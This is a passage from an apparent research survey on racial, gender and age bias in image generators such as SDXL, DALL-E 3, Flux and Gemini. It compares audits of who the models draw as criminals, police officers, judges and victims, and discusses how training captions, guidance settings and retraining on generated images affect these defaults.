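In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Their classifier labelled 47% of the people white and 33% Black. In a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, the same classifier labelled 63% white. The sample was evenly split by gender, but 65% of the people in SDXL's pictures were men. The researchers concluded that the training data can't fully explain SDXL's biases.

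That may be true, but they may have compared SDXL with the wrong data. They describe LAION-5B as its training set, but SDXL's developers report in *SDXL* (2023) that they pretrained the base model on "an internal dataset". The sample also came from a high-resolution subset of LAION-5B, included only images with "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man" in the caption, and left out faces smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. A fairer match for the prompt would be captions that include "person" and don't mention race.

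The wording of captions can create an apparent gap on its own, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They measured amplification for each occupation as:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, T is the percentage in the training pictures, and A is how much farther G is from 50% than T is. For "engineer", T was 25% and G was about 10%, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. But captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic". Among training pictures of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only about 10% showed women. Calculating T from only those pictures reduces A to zero.

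Across 62 occupations, excluding captions that mentioned gender lowered the average from 12.57 points to 8.66, and also selecting captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 4.35. Using the training captions themselves as prompts lowered it to 0.68. So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced its data when its prompts resembled its training captions.

But this doesn't explain SDXL's 47%. If captions mention race mainly for people who aren't white, a prompt without a race word should produce a whiter set of people than the data as a whole, but SDXL's was less white. A different training set seems a more likely explanation, perhaps along with later tuning or a classifier that labels generated faces differently from real ones.

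The settings used to generate a picture can also move the result. Most image models use *guidance*: at each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write this as:

guided prediction = prompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

They kept the trained model fixed and changed only such settings. In models trained on faces and on coloured digits, the output was less biased than the data at low w and more biased at high w. For "a portrait photo of a lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding drawing steps raised the share of the stereotyped gender from 94.9% to 98.7%.

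Guidance may matter a great deal for crime prompts, because it amplifies the change a crime word makes to the mix of people, not whichever group is largest. In an idealised model, each unit of w multiplies a group's share once more by its over-representation ratio, which is 0.78 for white people and 1.51 for Black people in the table. If the crime-captioned pictures contain two white people for every Black person, the output has roughly equal numbers of each at w = 1 and almost two Black people for every white person at w = 2. Real generators won't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Roos and colleagues did not test race or crime. But SDXL could in this way draw mostly Black people for "criminal", as AlDahoul and colleagues found, even if most of the people in its crime-captioned training pictures were white.

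### News, mugshots, stock photographs and drama

Web pictures with crime captions come from very different sources. News sites publish court and arrest photographs, and mugshot sites republish police booking photos, so both partly reflect whom the police arrest. Stock photos of burglars show models whom a photographer chose and dressed. Pictures captioned "gangster" or "assassin" probably include many film stills and video-game characters. Girrbach and colleagues grouped the pictures by caption word, not by type of website, so their figures can't show how much each source contributes.

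Research on American television gives some idea of what news coverage might add to the training data. *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers on Television News* (Dixon and Linz, 2000) compared local news in the Los Angeles area with arrest figures. Black people made up a larger share of lawbreakers on the news than of people arrested, while Latino and white people made up a smaller share. *Good Guys Are Still Always in White?* (Dixon, 2017) examined Los Angeles news again and found that Black people's share of perpetrators roughly matched the official figures, but white people were still overrepresented as victims and officers.

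The pattern was different in national news. In *The Changing Misrepresentation of Race and Crime on Network and Cable News*, Dixon and Williams (2015) found that Black people were underrepresented as violent perpetrators and Muslims were heavily overrepresented as terrorists. The finding about Muslims fits the very large rise for Middle Eastern people in LAION-400M. It also fits the topics that Girrbach and colleagues found most closely tied to Middle Eastern men, which include weapons and the military. These studies disagree partly because they cover different years and kinds of channel, and they all use official crime figures as a baseline, despite the flaws in those figures.

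Different kinds of entertainment may link crime to different racial groups. In *Portrayals of Crime, Race, and Aggression in "Reality-Based" Police Shows*, Oliver (1994) found that white people in these programmes were more often officers than suspects, while the reverse was true of Black and Hispanic people. Scripted drama could easily differ, because a series with a mostly white cast will tend to have mostly white villains. This evidence is about television, whereas a web collection holds only the stills and publicity pictures that people posted and captioned.

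### What nobody outside the companies can check

OpenAI and Google have not released the training pictures for their current image generators, so outsiders can't repeat the crime-word test on them. The companies also haven't disclosed how many of the pictures come from news archives, stock agencies or mugshot sites, or whether they removed crime pictures before training. Stable Diffusion's image data is public, but Seshadri and colleagues point out that the model processes prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

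LAION may not be representative of private training data. Girrbach and colleagues cite Al Sahili and colleagues (2025), who compared models of the same size and found more gender bias in the one trained on LAION-400M and more racial bias in the one trained on OpenAI's private data.

Developers now often use captions written by models, which could weaken the link between demographic groups and crime. When Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person in neutral language, only 0.1–0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime word. But these words were nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for white people.

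### Do generated pictures make the skew worse?

People post generated pictures online, where developers may collect them to train the next model. If the generated pictures are more skewed than the real ones, each round could add to the skew. Suppose 30% of the real pictures captioned "criminal" show Black people, while a generator asked for a criminal draws a Black person 80% of the time. The share rises to 35% if generated pictures make up a tenth of the pictures with that caption in the next training set, and to 55% if they make up half.

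In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in a collection of about 2.8 million with Stable Diffusion pictures, then trained new models on the result. Measures of gender, ethnicity, age and skin-tone bias rose in some tests and fell in others. They suggest that the generated pictures may have had much the same biases as the originals, or that blurry faces kept the new models from learning demographic features.

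The result is less reassuring than it looks because Chen and colleagues used the original captions as prompts, the condition in which Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification. People who post AI-generated pictures of criminals probably typed much shorter prompts that did not specify race. The new models also matched or captioned images rather than generating them.

Evidence of a harmful loop is stronger for text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on professional biographies it had written. In one version, the gap between its accuracy for men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 on their scale over five rounds, even though the model improved on a standard measure of fit to its training text. In another version, the gap reached 18.8 after two rounds, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By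 then the model had also become much worse at general-knowledge questions, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of recovery.

Training on generated data can also cause *model collapse*, in which a model's output becomes poorer and more uniform as it loses rare cases. A generator that seldom draws an elderly woman as a suspect might stop drawing her altogether. But the essay *Model Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have seen this mostly in experiments, and work cited in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that keeping enough real data limits the damage. It is plausible but unproven that recycling generated crime pictures amplifies their demographic defaults. Researchers could test this directly by training successive image generators on pictures made from short crime prompts and counting who appears as the suspect in each round.

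## Audits of image generators: who appears as the offender

When researchers asked image generators for a "thug", a "criminal" or an "inmate", they mostly got pictures of men, usually Black or dark-skinned. Prompts for a "terrorist" mostly produced Middle Eastern men. Nearly all of this evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022 and 2023. DALL-E 3, also from 2023, mostly depicted criminals as white. Audits of newer models rarely include crime prompts, so it isn't clear how far either result still holds.

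### The early audits, 2022 to 2024

The models tested in the audits from these years have all been succeeded by newer ones. The "person stealing" example comes from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A photo of the face of a thug" and generated 100 pictures for each. "A thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with features the researchers describe as stereotypically Black. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "an illegal person" produced brown faces.

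The researchers counted faces by race and gender in the images for occupations, but not in those for crime words. They described the crime images instead and printed ten chosen at random from each hundred, arguing that striking examples alert people to a risk better than rates alone. The study is good evidence that ordinary crime words could produce stereotyped images, but it can't show how often they did.

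They also object to some of the requests themselves. They argue that poor people have no particular look in common, so a model can draw "the face of a poor person" only by making assumptions about their appearance. The same is true of "an illegal person" or "a criminal". On this view, no mix of faces would make the picture accurate, though a more even mix would at least avoid singling out one group.

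For a 2023 analysis, Bloomberg reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 images for each of 14 jobs and each of three crime-related keywords, "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". Software classified the skin tone of the faces, counting Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6 as darker. The images for "inmate" showed about five darker-skinned people for every lighter-skinned one. How far this exceeds the ratio in real prisons depends on the baseline used, but the model clearly depicted inmates as darker-skinned by default.

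Bloomberg gave no percentage for "terrorist", but reported that the images consistently showed men with dark facial hair, often with head coverings. It contrasted this with a 2017 US government report, which found that far-right extremists had committed nearly three times as many deadly attacks in the United States since September 2001 as radical Islamists. That figure counts attacks, not attackers or people killed, and covers one country. Still, a generator that reflected American attacks seems unlikely to draw almost only stereotyped Muslim men.

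AlDahoul and colleagues used a much larger sample, with 10,000 SDXL pictures for each of eight attributes, including "criminal" and "terrorist". They sorted the faces with a classifier trained on real photographs. It labelled most of the criminals Black. The most common label for terrorists was Middle Eastern. The classifier labelled none of the 10,000 terrorist pictures as white, which gives a 95% interval of 0 to about 0.04% for the white share.

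That zero is striking because classifiers make mistakes, and this one would probably have labelled at least a few faces white if many had been ambiguous. The pictures probably contained very strong cues. When AlDahoul and colleagues examined SDXL's pictures of Middle Eastern men in general, nearly all had beards, brown skin and traditional clothing.

In the team's SDXL pictures of "a person", white people were the largest group, at 47%, while Latino and Middle Eastern people together made up only 12%. The largest group was Black people for "criminal" and Middle Eastern people for "terrorist". All the pictures came from the same model, so the crime words probably caused the change.

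### Audits published in 2025

*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) compared SDXL with two models from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. For "thug", SDXL produced four Black faces that looked like photographs from a police file. The study found the two newer models clearly less biased on this prompt, and for "terrorist" they produced masked figures, which hid their ethnicity. Four pictures are too few to measure the improvement, but the difference is a reason not to assume that every model behaves like SDXL.

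Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, tested Flux-1 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, and had several people label the pictures. They write that both models showed Middle Eastern people in over 90% of the pictures for "terrorist", but their tables show 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67% for Flux-1, with the other 33% of Flux-1's pictures showing white people. The tables are probably more accurate, because they give a full breakdown that adds up to 100%. Both models depicted every terrorist as a man.

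The lower figure for Flux-1 may come from a small set of pictures. Porikli and Porikli report generating more than 50 per topic and discarding distorted ones, but almost all the other Flux-1 percentages for a single ideology or belief are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 usable pictures per topic, or fewer.

Flux-1 also draws white people for nearly everything. In the same tests, it showed only white people for negative traits such as "ignorant" and "poor", and even "religious" produced only 20% Middle Eastern people. The jump to 67% for "terrorist" is therefore still very large. A model that draws white people by default can show a smaller share of minority offenders than SDXL and still respond strongly to a crime word.

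*Unveiling Bias* (Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result against the usual pattern. The researchers gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "Show me a picture of a criminal" 100 times, and one of them labelled the images. The criminals were 68.4% white, 14.3% Asian, 5.1% Black and 5.1% Latino, with the rest in other groups, and 93.9% were men. The 95% interval for the Black share runs from about 2% to 11%, well below the roughly 26% in the official figures used for comparison.

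The effect was even stronger for words about dishonesty. White people made up 93.3% of the people depicted for "corrupt" and 92.3% for "unethical", compared with 55.6% for "friendly" and 27.3% for doctors. In DALL-E 3, words associated with wrongdoing tended to produce more white people, the reverse of what AlDahoul and colleagues found in SDXL.

Cordero and colleagues suspect that OpenAI programmed the system to avoid the most harmful racial stereotypes. If so, the system can't simply have added the same diversity to every prompt, because the criminals would then have been about as mixed as the doctors. It might have diversified only harmless prompts, or it might have steered prompts about wrongdoing away from minorities, and the pictures are consistent with either explanation.

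In the published tables, the rows for "maid" and "mechanic" give identical shares for every racial group and both genders, including 88.9% women. Two sets of 100 pictures would almost never match so exactly, so one row is probably a copying error. The row for "criminal" shows no such problem, but another team should repeat the count, preferably with more than one rater.

### A composite face for each crime word

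*GLEaN* blends faces generated by SDXL into one portrait for each of 40 prompts. The researchers discarded pictures without a clear, front-facing face, aligned the rest by the eyes and nose, and took the median colour at every pixel. Software estimated each portrait's gender and expression and matched its skin to the ten-step Monk scale, where 10 is darkest.

All six crime prompts produced a man with dark skin. The portrait for "a convict" matched tone 9, and those for "a felon", "a gang member", "a drug dealer", "an inmate" and "a prisoner" matched tone 8. The portraits for "a doctor" and "a lawyer" matched tones 5 and 6.

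A median portrait doesn't show how many people looked different from it. If 600 of 1,000 felons had the same dark skin colour and the other 400 had the same light colour, the median would be the dark colour, just as if all 1,000 had it. *GLEaN* acknowledges that very different sets of pictures can produce similar portraits. SDXL may therefore have drawn some white felons, even though its median portrait for "a felon" has skin tone 8.

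The difference in tone between groups of prompts is more informative than any single tone, because faces that look white can fall at 5 or 6 on a ten-step scale from light to dark. In Balestri's test of neutral prompts, the faces in Google's images averaged between about 4 and 5 on the Monk scale, even after a correction for lighting, and software labelled almost all of them white. The *GLEaN* method has no comparable correction, so dim lighting in prison scenes could have made some of the offenders look darker.

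The researchers also tested whether people without technical training could see the bias. They recruited Americans to match the national population by gender, age, race and politics, and got 291 usable responses. Each person saw either the 40 portraits or a table giving the average skin tone and gender mix for the same prompts. Both groups then rated how male or female, and how light- or dark-skinned, the people in five broad categories had been. Participants did not see those categories while looking at the material, so they had to notice the patterns themselves.

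Both groups reported that the people in criminal roles were mostly male and substantially darker-skinned. Participants spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 seconds on the table, but how well they felt they understood the patterns did not differ significantly. Afterwards, their belief that AI treats groups equally fell by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in AI output fell by 0.51.

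The portraits therefore work about as well as a table and take less time. But all the participants saw biased results, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reported bias in a balanced set. The researchers note that some answers may reflect participants' existing beliefs about AI. They also warn that the portraits could reinforce the stereotype if people share them without an explanation.

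### Crime, or low status more generally?

The same models also drew darker skin for people society looks down on for reasons other than crime. Bloomberg counted darker skin in 70% of pictures of fast-food workers and 68% of those of social workers, compared with over 80% of those of inmates. AlDahoul and colleagues found that most of the people generated as "poor" were Black, as were most of those generated as "criminals". The *GLEaN* portraits allow a fuller comparison, and the averages below come from the tone of each portrait.

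| Group of prompts | Examples | Average Monk tone | Portraits of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal (6) | felon, inmate, drug dealer | 8.2 | 0 |
| Marginalised (6) | refugee, homeless person, welfare recipient | 7.8 | 1 |
| Benevolent (5) | volunteer, pastor, activist | 6.6 | 1 |
| Blue-collar (6) | janitor, farmer, cab driver | 6.5 | 0 |
| White-collar (17) | doctor, lawyer, professor | 5.9 | 4 |

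In SDXL's images, the criminals are more than two steps darker than the white-collar workers, but less than half a step darker than the marginalised group. Much of what looks like a crime default may therefore be a wider tendency to give dark skin to people with low status. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, found a related trend across versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer releases showed stigmatised identities with less light skin, and SDXL gave each identity a more uniform range of tones. They point out that the shift away from light skin, which would normally look like progress, also ties stigma more closely to groups that already face discrimination.

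SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned links between particular groups and particular words, as well as a general link between darker skin and disadvantage. SDXL mostly drew Black people for "poor" and Middle Eastern people for "terrorist". Both words are negative, so low status alone can't explain the difference. In Porikli and Porikli's test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only white men for "fascist", while 98% of the people it drew for "terrorist" were Middle Eastern.

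Facial expression does seem to depend on whether the prompt mentions a crime. The portraits of the drug dealer and the street vendor have the same skin tone, but the software gave the dealer a 67% probability of looking angry and the vendor 0.1%. *GLEaN* found that darker portraits tended to look angrier. That link may exist largely because crime words tended to produce both dark skin and angry faces.

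None of SDXL's six portraits of criminals shows a woman, but only six of all 40 portraits do, so the model may draw male criminals partly because it draws men for almost everything. DALL-E 3 gives stronger evidence of a specific link between criminals and men. Men made up 94% of the people it drew for "criminal", compared with 44% across ten occupation prompts that included "criminal". The 94% figure is close to the share of men among US prisoners, so the default is strong but not exaggerated by that baseline.

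### How wording changes the offender

A prompt can describe an offender by a label ("criminal"), a legal status ("convict"), an act ("a person stealing") or a type of offence ("drug dealer"). "Thug" is an insult that implies violence and carries a racial association in American speech, so images generated from it are a poor guide to what a neutral description would produce.

In SDXL, skin tone changed little whether the prompt named a legal status or an offence. "Felon", "inmate", "gang member" and "drug dealer" all produced tone 8. "Convict" produced a tone one step darker, but that difference is too small to interpret because the software picks the nearest of ten shades. Expression varied much more. The software gave the prisoner a 91% probability of looking angry and the convict 14%, though the two words often describe the same person.

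The prompt "a person suspected of a crime" probably matters most for fairness, because it describes someone who may be innocent. Nizam and Davis included it and "a person with a criminal record" in a test of four older models, and the uncorrected pictures leaned towards darker skin. Future audits could compare pictures of suspects and convicts from the same model to see whether an accusation alone brings out the stereotype.

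There is little evidence about whom image generators show committing criminal acts. Bianchi and colleagues described the people shown stealing but did not count them. Porikli and Porikli compared images of positive actions, such as studying, with images of negative ones, such as fighting. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of Black people rose from 16% for positive actions to 45% for negative ones. In Flux-1, it fell slightly, from 18% to 15%. Fighting is not always a crime, and the figures pool several actions, so they don't show who would appear in a burglary. None of these audits used a prompt such as "a person robbing a bank", which specifies the offence but not the robber's appearance.

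Fraud is an even bigger gap in these audits, which mostly cover drug dealing, gang membership and terrorism, all offences with strong ethnic stereotypes. The closest they come is DALL-E 3's pictures of a "corrupt" person, who was always a man and was white in 93% of them, compared with 68% for "criminal". But "corrupt" describes a character trait, and DALL-E 3 was the only model that already drew mostly white criminals. A proper test would prompt the same generator for "a person arrested for fraud" and "a person arrested for robbery", then compare the two sets.

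### What still holds for newer models

The table lists the counts and descriptions of offenders in order of the audits' publication, but recent audits don't always test recent models. *GLEaN*, published in 2026, tests SDXL, which was released in 2023.

| Audit | Model | Crime prompts | Pictures per prompt | Rating method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, 2022 | Stable Diffusion (2022) | thug, terrorist, person stealing | 100 | Researchers' description | Black thugs and thieves, brown bearded terrorists |
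| Bloomberg, 2023 | Stable Diffusion | inmate, drug dealer, terrorist | 300 | Skin-colour software, gender by eye | Over 80% of inmates darker-skinned |
| AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024 | SDXL (2023) | criminal, terrorist | 10,000 | Race classifier | Criminals mostly Black, no white terrorists |
| *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, 2025 | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux (2023–2024) | thug, terrorist | 4 | Description | Black thugs in SDXL, less bias in the others |
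| Porikli and Porikli, 2025 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), Flux-1 (2024) | terrorist | Over 50 generated | Several people | 98% and 67% Middle Eastern |
| Cordero and colleagues, 2025 | DALL-E 3 (2023) | criminal | 100 | One person | 68% white, 5% Black |
| *GLEaN*, 2026 | SDXL (2023) | felon, convict and four others | Over 1,000 | Software, on a composite | Dark-skinned men for all six |

There is strong evidence that Stable Diffusion models up to SDXL tend to depict offenders as Black or dark-skinned. Separate teams found this using different prompts and different ways of rating the pictures. The stereotype of the Middle Eastern terrorist also appears in Flux-1, another company's model. DALL-E 3's results for "criminal" contradict the finding about Black or dark-skinned offenders, and the small tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux suggest that the pattern weakened in some later models.

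Most 2026 audits of newer systems did not test who appears as the offender by default. The audit Mucher and colleagues published in November 2026 included no crime prompts. *Physiognomy Revisited* tested Google and OpenAI models on criminality, but it specified a race in every request, so its results can't show a racial default.

Dai and colleagues used a vision-language model to rate, on a scale of 0 to 5, how strongly images generated from neutral prompts showed a known stereotype. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the older Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.22, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image averaged 3.16. These scores come from scenes chosen because Qwen-Image had strong defaults for them, not from ordinary prompts, but they show that newer models share many of the same defaults. The study groups its results by type of stereotype, such as race, religion or profession, and gives no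 separate figure for crime.

Balestri's neutral prompts provide the baseline that a crime audit of a recent commercial model would need. GPT Image 1.5 drew 38 Black people in 1,600 pictures, or 2.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew none in 1,600, so the upper bound of the 95% interval is about 0.24%. The default "person" in both models was a young white adult, with an average age of 27 in Gemini's pictures and 32 in GPT Image's.

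Gemini's neutral pictures include so few Black people that adding a crime word to the prompt could have a large racial effect even if most of the criminals were white. Suppose 5% of Gemini's criminals were Black, as in DALL-E 3. That would be below almost any official baseline, but at least 20 times the share in Gemini's neutral pictures. Someone who looked only at the criminals would conclude that the model avoids drawing Black offenders, and would miss that Black people rarely appear unless the prompt mentions crime.

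An audit would need to make the same comparison for gender. Of the people Gemini drew for neutral prompts, 94% were women, so a mostly male set of criminals would reverse its default. The same set from GPT Image 1.5 would be a smaller change. The neutral prompt would also have to match the wording of the crime prompt closely. GPT Image 1.5 drew women in 36% of its pictures for "a person" and 73% for "someone", so an auditor who compared "someone suspected of a crime" with "a person" could mistake the effect of "someone" for an effect of the accusation.

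## Audits of image generators: who appears as the officer and the victim

Auditors have studied officers and victims far less than offenders. Generators usually draw police officers as men, which isn't in itself a skew because most police officers are men. Audits report the race of the officers depicted even less often than their gender. There seem to be no published counts of who appears for prompts such as "a crime victim" or "a domestic violence survivor".

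### Police officers and the workforce baseline

*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, lists these figures for US police officers: 15.1% are women, and 61.6% have light skin, 25.1% medium and 13.3% dark. The skin-tone figures are proxies, probably converted from race, so they are rougher than the figure for women. The benchmark also lists 8.9% of officers as 65 or older, which looks high for a job that many people leave in their fifties. It uses the word "lawman", which implies a gender, so an audit of defaults should use "police officer" instead.

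*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested "police" as one of 12 occupations, with ten pictures per occupation from each model, and found that the officers were predominantly male. Ten pictures are too few to show whether a model underrepresents women, because a generator that matched the US police workforce, which is 15.1% women, would still produce ten men out of ten about one time in five. An auditor would need at least 22 pictures with no women before the 95% interval excluded 15.1%.

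*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) compared generated images of police officers with US labour statistics, using two models that are now long out of date. Stable Diffusion overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce, and DALL-E 2 underrepresented them. "Police officer" was one of only six occupations where the two models erred in opposite directions.

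Broader audits suggest that newer models exaggerate the share of men in male-dominated jobs. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared pictures from five models with US workforce figures for 365 occupations. Depending on the model, men were overrepresented in 79–88% of the occupations that are mostly male in reality. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the image generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Of those 11, only newscaster is known to have a male majority in the US workforce. The 2023 result for Stable Diffusion shows that a single job can depart from this pattern, so these audits suggest but don't establish that police officers follow it.

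Two tests of the same product can also disagree. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women in the Finnish workforce. For the group dominated by men, DALL-E 3 drew no women, while another generator, Ideogram, drew women 35% of the time. But when Cordero and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for a construction worker, 47.5% of the pictures showed women, although only about 6% of real construction workers are women. Differences in prompt wording or test date, or changes to OpenAI's prompt rewriter, could explain the gap. Because the results differ so much, only a direct test could show how DALL-E 3 draws police officers. Cordero and colleagues' 28 prompts did not include a police officer, guard, judge or victim.

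### The race of guards and judges

The largest sample of images for a job close to policing comes from AlDahoul and colleagues, who generated 10,000 pictures of a security guard with SDXL. Their classifier labelled 87.5% of the guards Black. They didn't test "police officer", so there is no police result to compare with this one. The table compares the guards with other figures from the same model.

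| SDXL prompt | Black | White | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | 87.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Soldier | 57.4% | 31.1% | 0.01% |
| Cleaner | 53.5% | 14.1% | 10.1% |
| Firefighter | 50.0% | 40.5% | 0% |
| Lawyer | 20.7% | 56.4% | 7.0% |
| Pilot | 8.9% | 78.4% | 0.5% |
| Person | 33% | 47% | 35% |

A police uniform is not enough reason to expect SDXL to draw an officer as Black. Its images of soldiers and firefighters fit a tendency to draw people in uniform as Black, but it drew pilots, who also wear uniforms, as mostly white. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that security guard and cleaner are both low-prestige jobs. Low prestige may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the large gap between the two. The job prompts also asked for a close-up headshot, but the "person" prompt did not, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

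Another test of SDXL, *GLEaN*, casts some doubt on AlDahoul and colleagues' finding that nearly nine in ten security guards were Black. Its composite portrait of a guard matches tone 6 on the Monk scale, the same as its lawyer and two steps lighter than its felon. With that share of Black faces, the composite should have been darker. *GLEaN* used the bare prompt "a security guard", while AlDahoul and colleagues added phrases such as "ultra quality" and told the model to avoid cartoons and black-and-white pictures. Either the extra wording changed who appeared, or one of the measurements is wrong. In both tests, SDXL depicted the guard as a man.

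Image generators tend to depict judges as lighter-skinned and male. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 400 pictures of judges with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and software labelled 68.8% of them white. That was the highest white share among the 20 occupations they tested, but the shares for librarians and receptionists fall within its 95% interval of about 64% to 73%. They checked the software's gender labels by hand, but not its race labels. They list only mechanic and pilot as exceptions to the underrepresentation of women, so all four versions presumably drew a smaller share of female judges than the 34% found in the US.

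The *GLEaN* judge is also a man. Expression software gave him a 99% probability of looking happy, while the prisoner looked angry. A courtroom picture that combined these defaults would strongly hint to viewers whom to trust, even if both men had the same skin tone.

No audit seems to give counts for "detective" or "prison guard". US labour statistics list both jobs separately from police officers, so each would need its own baseline. An auditor would also have to choose a country for the baseline. If the prompt doesn't name one, the uniform in the picture may be a better guide than the auditor's own location.

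### People in danger

The closest systematic evidence on victims comes from EmergencyBias, an August 2026 test of accident scenes by Tang and colleagues. Its six scenarios include two falls and a flood, but none depicts a crime or deliberate harm.

The prompts described an emergency and asked for the reaction of a "nearby person". The version that tests defaults gave no demographic details. Three multimodal language models then labelled the person in crisis and the nearest bystander in each picture, and the majority label counted. Men made up 85.7% of the people in crisis and 69.0% of the nearest bystanders. Few people in either role were old (7.9% and 3.4%) or dark-skinned (4.8% and 6.3%). Four human annotators checked a sample of 400 pictures, but the study's agreement rates cover what the bystander was doing, not gender, age or skin tone.

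Tang and colleagues summarise the skew with a demographic bias score. For an attribute with n groups, where pᵢ is the share of group i, it is:

score = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|

The baseline is therefore equal shares. The gender score for the person in crisis is the average of |0.857 − 0.5| and |0.143 − 0.5|, multiplied by 100, which is 35.7. The gender score for the bystander is 19.0, and the average of the two roles is 27.3. Tang and colleagues average the scores for gender, age and skin tone to get an overall score. A model that always drew the same kind of person would score about 46 overall, because the maximum is 50 for an attribute with two groups and 44 for one with three.

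Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall score, at 17.55, and Qwen-Image-2512 had the highest, at 37.12. FLUX.1-dev scored 36.66, and the other four models scored between 23 and 25. All seven had a clear skew by this measure, though equal shares are a questionable target for accidents. Men drown more often than women, for example, so a realistic majority of men among drowning victims would count as bias.

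The comparison with ordinary scenes partly avoids that problem. Pooled across the models, the gender score was 15.5 in matched scenes without an emergency and 27.3 in the emergencies. Danger itself seems to lead the models to draw more men. This may not hold for crime. A model that draws a man struggling in a river could easily draw a woman for "a victim of domestic violence", and only a test with that prompt would show whether it does.

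### Children who look older than they are

*Adultification* is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more mature than other girls of the same age. Research on people has linked it to harsher treatment by schools and the police. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested whether image generators draw Black girls that way. The researchers asked four models for pictures of a Black or white girl aged 10, 14 or 18 in a dress, with a word describing her as attractive. They then had 192 people in the United States estimate the girls' ages from the pictures. The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked than the white girls.

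| Age in the prompt | Meta's generator | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level for Meta at ages 14 and 18, Playground at 18, and Stable Diffusion at 10 and 18. Castleman and Korolova conclude that Meta's generator and Playground show adultification, but that the other two do not show it consistently.

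This could matter for pictures of victims. If a generator illustrates a story about a missing 14-year-old with a girl who looks 16, readers may think she is more able to look after herself, or more to blame for what happened. But the evidence for this is weak. The gaps are largest at 18, when the person is legally an adult, and small or reversed at 10. Every prompt specified race, so the study doesn't show which children a generator draws by default. The prompts also described the girls' looks, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with "a missing child" or "a child victim of a crime".

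The closest thing to a default for a vulnerable child is the *GLEaN* portrait for "an orphan", the only woman among its six portraits of marginalised people. *GLEaN* connects this with the idea that women need men's protection. One composite is weak evidence, especially as the refugee and the homeless person are both men. The software also gave the orphan a 48% probability of looking angry, which fits poorly with the image of a helpless child.

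### Scenes with two or three roles

No audit seems to have measured how often image generators pair, for example, a light-skinned victim with a dark-skinned offender. Wan and Chang tested how DALL-E 3 depicts pairs of workers, but they examined only gender.

Tang and colleagues labelled two people in each picture, a bystander and a person in crisis, but scored the roles separately. Light-skinned people made up 43% of the bystanders and 27% of the people in crisis, so anywhere from 16% to 43% of the pictures could show a light-skinned bystander near a darker-skinned person in crisis. Counting the pairs in their labels would give the exact figure.

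They also recorded whether the bystander helped. Gemini depicted the most even mix of people, but it had a larger gap between demographic groups in helping than GPT Image 1.5, which had the smallest gap of the seven models. In images from ByteDance's Seedream 5, one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other. A crime audit should likewise record who draws a weapon, who runs and who gives first aid, because a model that depicts an even mix of people can still show some groups taking these actions more often than others.

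There is one test of role assignment for a crime, but it uses text instead of pictures. Castleman and Korolova asked language models to invent profiles for two girls with names associated with different races, then decide which girl had committed a misdemeanour and which had been wrongly accused. None of the four models blamed girls with Black names significantly more often than girls with white names. Llama 3.1 70B blamed the white girl about 59% of the time when she was paired with an Asian girl. When asked which girl should be suspended from school and which should get detention, GPT-4o suspended the Black girl about 58% of the time. Castleman and Korolova suspect that developers have worked harder on bias about crime than on bias about school discipline. The same design would work for pictures, though an image generator might behave differently.

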